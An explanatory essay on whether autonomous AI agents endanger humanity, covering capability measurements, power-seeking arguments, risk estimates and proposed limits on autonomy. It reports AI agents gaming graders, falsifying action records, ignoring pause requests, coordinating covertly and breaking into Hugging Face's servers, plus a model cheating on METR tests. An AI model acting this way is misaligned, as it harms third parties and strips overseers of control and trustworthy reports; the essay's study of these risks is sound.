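# Do AI systems that act on their own endanger humanity, and can developers afford caution when rivals may not share it?

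## What does it mean for an AI system to act on its own, and what is the worry?

An autonomous AI system is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, without a person approving each one. Companies sell such systems to write software, do research and run errands online. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also use these systems heavily in their own work. People disagree about whether the systems endanger society, or even humanity's survival. They also disagree about whether a developer who takes that danger seriously can act on it without falling too far behind competitors, at home or in countries such as China and Russia, that carry on as before.

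Autonomy here means the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. A chatbot that helps a family plan a week in Lisbon has little autonomy. It suggests dates, names some hotels and drafts a message asking a neighbour to feed the cat. It may be wrong about all of this, but nothing happens until someone in the family books the trip or sends the message.

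Suppose an AI agent can browse the web and read a family's calendar, but asks for approval before each step. It finds a flight, fills in the form and asks whether to buy. A parent notices that the return flight lands at two in the morning on a school day, and refuses. If the same agent had the family's credit card, email account and a budget, and were left alone for a day, it could buy those tickets, book a non-refundable hotel to match, move a medical appointment that clashed and write to the school. Each step would build on the one before, and nobody would check any of them until the money had been spent.

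All three systems could use the same model and differ only in the tools and permissions around it. Many arrangements fall in between, such as an agent that may read anything but spend no more than fifty euros. If a parent clicks "yes" forty times without reading, the agent is effectively autonomous even though it formally needs approval.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act, see the result and act again. The model alone only turns text into more text. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, says it combines the model with a "scaffold", ordinary software that supplies the tools and manages the loop.

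The scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a browser, a command line and an email account. The model writes text that includes a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools, such as a flight search for a certain date. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model, which produces the next request. This continues until the model's output marks the job as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or the amount of text.

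That running record is the agent's short-term memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so for long jobs many scaffolds condense the older part of the record or let the agent write notes to a file and reread them later.

Where human approval is required, the scaffold pauses for it before carrying out the model's request. Removing that pause can be as simple as changing a setting, and it doesn't change the model. A developer can therefore test a model carefully and still not know how much freedom its customers will give it.

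### How much agents can do unattended

As of late 2026, agents do a good deal of skilled work at the companies that make them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

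The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November on how often agents complete delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of that gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the period. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which is possible because most researchers run several at once.

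Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

The best-known attempt to put a single number on all this is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

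P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h the formula gives one half. So the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, crediting the news site The Information, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The trend was slower at first. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little more than three in a year,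 while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. Even people close to the measurements have underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about one chance in five that it would pass 40 hours.

A week-long horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it works unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR compares agents to a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, on self-contained tasks that a program can grade, so a week-long horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week. The score also counts only successes. An agent that gives up and one that deletes the project folder both count as failures, although the difference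 between them is most of what matters for judging danger.

The exact value is also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and the organisation later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. Cotra quotes an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newest suite has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and found that a systematic error of plausible size would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forty-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate, because the doubling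 time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Even the trend needs careful reading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to thirty minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Progressing from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from thirty-minute tasks to five-hour ones, though both are tenfold increases.

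When METR (2026) tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon varied greatly depending on how METR treated such runs.

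The most serious doubt is whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It puts the real-world horizon at 80% reliability at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times higher. The 16-minute figure is consistent with agents finishing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, because OpenAI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 46% to 35% when the length doubles. With those two rates, the formula above gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 16 minutes. Real work seems to contain short tasks that agents fail and long ones that they manage, and a person handing over a job cannot easily tell which tasks the agent will complete.

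AI models are particularly weak at judgment. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, which is hard when nobody can check the answer quickly. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models designed new tests for METR to use. The staff found none of the tests useful, though the best model came close to the required standard, and a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models tested, including the two strongest on Epoch's own index, met the standard for an employee.

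Agents in late 2026 can do long stretches of technical work alone, but not reliably, and they do better when a machine can check the result. They are still some way from being artificial colleagues, but they can already do damage, since an agent needs no judgment to send money or delete files.

### Four kinds of harm

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause: people who intend harm, competition, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape their makers' control. Competition is perhaps better seen as a pressure that makes the other three more likely. But growing dependence on AI, which the paper discusses under competition, is a harm in itself. The four dangers are then misuse, accident, misalignment and gradual dependence.

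In misuse, a person directs an AI system to do something terrible and it complies. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated computer designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Autonomous agents would add the labour to act on such designs, so one person with a dozen agents might carry out a plot that once needed a dozen willing accomplices.

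Accidents can happen without bad intent. The holiday agent that booked around a bad flight is a small example. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle as large ones, and they also include a developer leaking a dangerous model by mistake.

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests is a mild case, because METR wanted the model to solve problems and it pursued passing scores instead. Misalignment differs from an accident in that the system may be working very well, but toward an unintended aim. Some theorists expect a capable misaligned system to resist correction because of instrumental convergence, the claim that capable agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. If the system resisted successfully, the result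 would be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct, stop or contain it.

Gradual dependence can lead to the same outcome without a misaligned system or a sudden crisis. A company might hand its purchasing to agents because they are cheaper, then its scheduling, then the job of checking the purchasing agents. Its competitors might do the same. Each decision may be sensible at the time, but ten years later nobody on staff would know how the work was done before, and although someone could still shut the agents down, doing so would leave the shelves empty.

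Any of the four could cause serious harm without being an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. The test is whether recovery is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues put the deaths from the Black Death at 200 million, equivalent to four billion today, and humanity recovered. A lasting dystopia could be existential even if nobody died. Evidence of serious harm therefore does not settle whether AI agents could cause an existential catastrophe. If an agent emptied thousands of bank accounts, that would prove agents can be dangerous but would give little evidence about the risk of extinction.

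### The two claims

Some people argue that AI systems able to act on their own pose a risk to society because they can act before anyone is able to check or reverse what they do. A stronger version of the claim is that sufficiently capable systems of this kind could cause an existential catastrophe. Its proponents include AI safety researchers, some of the scientists who built the field of AI, and people at the companies that make the agents. OpenAI wrote in September that whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, must depend on preserving human control.

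The other claim is that one developer's caution may achieve little if its rivals do not match it. Another company, or a government such as China's or Russia's, would build the dangerous system anyway, and the careful developer would lose its lead and its influence. Company executives, investors and national-security officials often use this argument against a slowdown. In 2026 several people called for pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast the most capable AI improves, and any such proposal faces this objection. Many safety researchers accept the claim too. Hendrycks and colleagues write that competition could drive developers to release unsafe systems "despite this being in no one's best interest", and they propose regulation and international coordination in response.

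## Does the ability to act on its own make a machine dangerous?

A thermostat acts on its own when it measures the temperature and switches the boiler on or off. If it breaks, the house gets cold. An aircraft's automatic controls do far more, and can kill people when they fail. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic system on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed down the noses of two airliners because of false sensor readings, and 346 people died. The system did nothing to stop regulators from then grounding the aircraft or engineers from changing its software. Neither machine threatens society as a whole, so it is too strong to say that every autonomous system does.

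Autonomy becomes dangerous on that scale only in combination with other things. The system must be capable enough to do great harm, and it must be aiming at something other than what people want. It must have access to things that matter, such as money, computer networks, laboratories or weapons. And people must be unable to stop the harm in time or repair it afterwards. Autonomy adds to the danger because it removes the moment at which a person could notice a wrong aim and refuse, as the parent did with the flight that landed at two in the morning. (Misuse can be just as harmful, but it doesn't depend on the system's own aims.)

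A more careful version of the argument goes like this:

1. Developers will build AI systems that plan and act without step-by-step approval, and that outdo people at work that brings power, such as science, engineering and strategy.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that their developers did not intend.
3. They will have access to the means of doing great harm.
4. Whatever their aims are, staying switched on and gaining resources will usually help to achieve them, so the systems will have a reason to resist correction.
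5. A capable enough system will resist successfully.
6. Such systems could therefore do harm that nobody can stop or undo, up to an existential catastrophe.

Philosophers have argued most about the fourth step, because it separates AI agents from ordinary dangerous machines. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts AI agents with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or outwit the people containing it, as a capable agent with the wrong aims might.

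### From Wiener to Bostrom

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, made an early version of the argument in 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He worried that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may learn that it is doing the wrong thing only after it has finished. He argued that they should therefore make sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He recalled the story of the monkey's paw, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. The machine Wiener described does irreversible harm because it has the wrong aim and acts too quickly for people to stop it, even though it doesn't resist them.

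In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine might resist being switched off. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It has no feelings about being switched off, but it can't win games while it is off, so it will try to stay on unless its designers take special care. It will also have reason to copy itself onto other machines and acquire more computing power, since both would help it win.

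The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis with two parts in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent system will have sensible goals. The second, instrumental convergence, holds that systems with different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves and their present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a use for more computers, and people might get in the way of its acquiring them.

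Together, the two theses explain why an odd but harmless-sounding aim might be dangerous. But they are claims about agents in general, and Bostrom argued for them informally. Mathematics can help determine whether "most" goals really give an agent reason to stay switched on.

### A theorem about staying switched on

Suppose an agent has to choose between two buttons. The first shuts it down for good. The second keeps it running, after which it can settle permanently in a red room, a blue room or a green room. We know nothing about what it values, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Leaving ties aside, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best three times in four. With n rooms, the chance that staying on is best is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 rooms. The agent would usually choose to stay on even without a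 survival instinct, because staying on gives it access to more of the outcomes it might want.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In this standard mathematical model, an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

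Turner and colleagues' theorem counts the ways of assigning any given set of values to outcomes, so it doesn't require goals to be drawn at random. For example, the values 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 falls on one of the rooms in 18 of these and on shutdown in the other six. They proved that a similar majority exists in many environments. Roughly, if the states an agent can end up in after one choice include a copy of those it can end up in after another, then at least as many assignments favour the first choice as favour the second. When shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and there are several other places to settle, most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. This version of the result applies to agents that care about their average reward over the very long run.

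They also defined power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s already, V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E means the average over the goals it might have. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with present ones. The fraction in front converts a running total into something like an average per step. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, while standing in front of the three rooms has a power of 3/4, the expected best of three draws. (That this equals the three in four above is an accident of using an even spread.)

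One of their illustrations is the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, including many unrelated to the usual score, therefore favour staying alive.

Turner and colleagues describe several limits to their result. Seeking power can delay an agent in reaching its goal. In one small environment in the paper, the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. In real tasks, the agent usually can't observe the whole situation, and trained systems rarely behave optimally. Designers also try to specify good goals rather than pick them at random. Turner and colleagues state explicitly that they don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

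### Do trained systems resemble agents with random goals?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these limits are serious enough to stop the theorems from supporting the case for existential risk. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the others and which Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

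In another of his examples, someone meets an old lady and can help, mug, insult or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of the four acts, helping ranks best in only a quarter of the possible orderings. The arithmetic is the same as for the shutdown button, but nobody would conclude that a reasonably decent person will probably harm her. Counting possible goals, like counting bad options, is a poor way to predict what an agent will do if something has shaped its values.

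Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can wander inside it but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. In the button example, a Dreamland of five states would reduce the chance that staying out is best from three in four to three in eight. A defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the five states are much the same. That seems right, but then the agent's choice depends on what it values, and we can't predict it just by counting states.

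Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, instead accepts the random goals for the sake of argument. He doubts that they are realistic, since training a system for a task presumably makes it more likely to want to do that task. He asks what a perfectly rational agent with such goals would tend to choose, and finds that it would favour choices that leave less to chance, protect its present desires, or give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. The three biases he does find are also weak, since he counts any probability above an even share. With ten options, one with an 11% chance of being chosen would count as favoured.

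Gallow also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. An agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

A good reply to part of this is that nearly all the best plans may start the same way, even if any two particular plans are equally likely to be best. Shutdown has an even chance of beating the red, blue or green room when compared with each separately, yet three times in four the best of the four outcomes requires staying on. So if most good plans begin with gathering resources, an agent will probably gather them. Good plans for fetching milk don't begin that way, but good plans for curing a disease or running a company for twenty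 years might well. Instrumental convergence is therefore more plausible for agents with large, long-term projects than for agents in general.

Philosophers disagree about individual items on Bostrom's list too. Gallow's results support the idea that a rational agent will protect its present goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue against this idea. They say an agent that drops a goal isn't being irrational, because it isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. They may be right about rationality, but an agent that can foresee a change of goals still has a practical reason to prevent it beforehand, which is what matters for safety. Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and Bostrom's argument needs an account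 of this.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that agents can tend to seek power even if their policies aren't optimal. It is enough that they are retargetable, meaning that changing some setting redirects them from one outcome to another. If more outcomes require power than don't, most settings will produce an agent that seeks it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that most reward settings will make trained systems seek power, to the extent that those systems optimise the reward developers trained them on.

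A lot depends on that "in so far as". Thorstad replies that the extension to trained systems is a conjecture, and that a system doesn't necessarily learn to want the reward used to train it. Turner himself later agreed that thinking about optimal policies had been misguided. In his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says there isn't good evidence that language models will become an existential risk without anyone directing them to a large task. He worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and misuse by states.

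The theorems show that a preference for staying switched on can arise without a human-like instinct, and that a designer who left an agent's goals to chance would probably get one that avoids shutdown. But developers don't leave goals to chance, so how dangerous their systems are depends on how reliably training produces the intended aims, which can't be determined from theorems about goals in general.

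### How badly could training go wrong?

Training can produce the wrong aim in two well-known ways. First, a developer may reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, the reward may be fine, but the system may learn something that only coincided with it during training. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to value keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

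Thorstad accepts that problems like these will occur and that some will go undetected, but he doubts they will grow large enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The famous examples also involve very simple systems, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, a scenario the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used as a warning. Its answer was no, and it gave the right moral reasons.

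This is evidence that the model understands the instruction, which earlier writers on AI risk often didn't expect. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent will do. A person can explain why cheating is wrong and then cheat. In its tests, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code, and the model could presumably have explained why nobody wanted that. We could be reassured only if the model's understanding guided its actions over a long task, even with a strong reward for doing something else.

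Even an agent that wants power may not do everything it can to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. But states also hold back because other states can retaliate, and the argument for catastrophe concerns AI systems that have become too capable for anyone to retaliate against.

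Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, rejects both the most reassuring and the most alarming views. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that experience has already refuted the idea that an AI system can no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner or a model aeroplane can. Developers "grow" models more than they build them, he says, and the results have included deception and blackmail in tests. He also rejects the claim that training will inevitably make capable systems seek power, calling it a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof. In his view, it assumes a system that relentlessly pursues a single narrow goal, while real models pick up a wide range of human-like motives and personalities from the text they learn from.

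Writers more alarmed than Amodei replied that he had misdescribed their position, and that it doesn't depend on an AI having a single goal. They argue that power is as useful to an agent that wants both paperclips and staples as to one that wants only paperclips, and especially useful to an agent that hasn't yet decided what it wants. They also expect the messy psychology of present models to matter less as models become more capable, much as people's quirks matter less in fields they have mastered.

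They are right that the number of goals makes little difference, but it matters a great deal what the goals are. An agent that wants to make staples as well as paperclips still has no reason to leave people in charge, whereas one that also cares strongly about people's freedom does. The disagreement is therefore about whether training can instil that concern firmly enough for it to survive large gains in capability. The alarmed side expects the concern to erode or to have been shallow all along. Amodei hopes that training a model's character will make the concern hold in new situations, but admits that nobody can be sure it will.

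Amodei also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. He argues that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control make a dangerous combination, and that developers can't foresee all the ways it could go wrong. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of these behaviours will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme, for instance by deciding that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. It might conclude that it is inside a video game and must defeat the other players, or imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on. Amodei doesn't claim that any particular one of these is likely.

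He also does not think that well-behaved AI systems could keep the others in check. Companies train their models with similar methods and often derive many systems from a few base models, so the systems may all fail in the same way at the same time.

I find this version harder to dismiss than the argument from random goals, because observation can support or undermine it.

It is also vaguer, since "some fraction of some fraction" of strange behaviours could mean many or almost none. Amodei's company builds these systems, so he has a commercial interest in the view that the danger is real but manageable.

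### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith breaks the whole argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its models.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
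| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
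| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise in the report.

Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% because a system needs to be safe just in the situations it will actually meet, and because tests should reveal many problems before release. On the fourth, he expects warning shots (smaller failures that alert people in time) but doubts that everyone will respond. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. People might recall products, pass laws or ban certain systems, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. These corrections could still fail if capabilities grew very quickly, or if misaligned systems behaved well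 until they were strong enough not to need to.

Multiplying probabilities like this can give an estimate that is too low or too high. People tend to hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more steps comes out less likely. When they judge a later premise, they may also fail to fully assume that the earlier ones are true. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower limit for this kind of disaster. But the estimate may also be too high, because Carlsmith mentions that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

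Thorstad objects mainly to the third and fourth premises, which rest on instrumental convergence. Halving the probabilities of both would lower the estimate to 1.3%. On the other hand, companies now sell AI agents and rely on them in their own work, which makes the second premise look close to settled and the first much more likely than it was in 2021. Treating those two as certain and leaving the rest at Carlsmith's values gives 9.9%. Even that may be too low by Carlsmith's own reasoning, because his optimism about the third premise came partly from having fifty years to work on the problem.

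The calculation is most useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who arrive at 1% and 10% may agree about almost everything except how well training works and how quickly others would respond to a failure.

### Less autonomy, or none

If autonomy is part of what makes these systems dangerous, developers could build systems with less of it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face describe a scale of autonomy. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use, and then whether to carry on with another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code without human control. The researchers conclude that the risk to people rises as people give up more control, and they want developers to stop short of the top level.

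The thermostat, which is harmless even though it needs no approval, doesn't contradict this because Mitchell and colleagues are comparing AI agents with one another. If the model and its tools stay the same, giving it more freedom does remove chances to catch mistakes. Their concerns are also mostly more ordinary than extinction, and include privacy, security and false information. An agent could cause such harm without seeking power, for example by sending a family's medical records to the wrong address.

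Requiring a person to approve a system's actions has two weaknesses. Someone asked to approve forty steps may stop paying attention and click "yes" each time. And if the system is much more capable than the person and has aims of its own, it may be able to make a harmful step look harmless. Approval limits what a misaligned system can do without persuading someone, but it doesn't correct the system's aims.

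Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and his colleagues want to build AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, with a probability for each. Another would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. Developers would train the system to be accurate, not to please users or bring about any outcome. It could help with research, including research on AI safety. If it really had no goals, instrumental convergence would give it no reason to resist being switched off.

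*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses a related proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which advanced AI would consist of many separate services and wouldn't need to be a single agent, but it adds that there may still be pressure towards agents. That is also the main difficulty for Bengio's proposal. Anyone with access to a very good predictor could repeatedly ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal, carry out the answer and report the result back to it. The predictor would have no aims, but the combination would behave very much like an agent. A predictor that understood biology well enough to cure diseases could also help someone cause one, so it would need protection against misuse.

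The two proposals address different dangers. Developers can already require human approval, which works best when the person can understand what the agent is about to do. A predictor without goals is meant for systems too capable for people to supervise, but developers would have to train it differently from today's agents, and nobody has yet shown that it can match them.

Bengio and colleagues expect some companies to build agents anyway, and they suggest using the Scientist AI as a safeguard. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be strict, because small risks add up over many actions. If each action carried a one in a million chance of disaster, an agent that took a million actions would have about a 63% chance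 of causing at least one disaster. A strict limit would also block some useful actions, which would make the agent slower and less attractive to customers than a competitor's agent without the safeguard.

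## What have AI agents done that nobody asked them to do?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't asked them to, and took about a week to find out. Until then, the debate about what agents do when training goes wrong had drawn mostly on theory, small experiments and staged scenarios. Within weeks, Anthropic and a British government institute had found smaller incidents in their own tests.

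### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the public evidence comes from two accounts published on the same day in August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report.

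OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let many of them run for days. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from helping with hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had caught cheating in June.

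Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages in an internal store of software packages that the other agents also used. It asked for ideas, and others soon replied. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

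Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's grading program checked only the flag. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also read the record of their work and fail them for how they got the flag. They spent the next few days trying to defeat that check, which OpenAI had never set up.

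Hundreds of agents shared the work. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify the records of their actions. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, sometimes after others had pressed them to. Agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead.

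The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Agents got into the company's servers the next day, and hundreds stopped work on other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

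Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff made the connection only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents that had broken into part of its own research systems.

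The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The damage could have been much worse, because one agent had a key that would have let it delete machines Hugging Face was using. It decided that deleting them would be unethical but carried on with the rest of the attack.

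OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another during training. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, and they decided it didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were communicating again within a day. The managers who handled the outage had not understood that the messages mattered.

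### How far to trust the investigation

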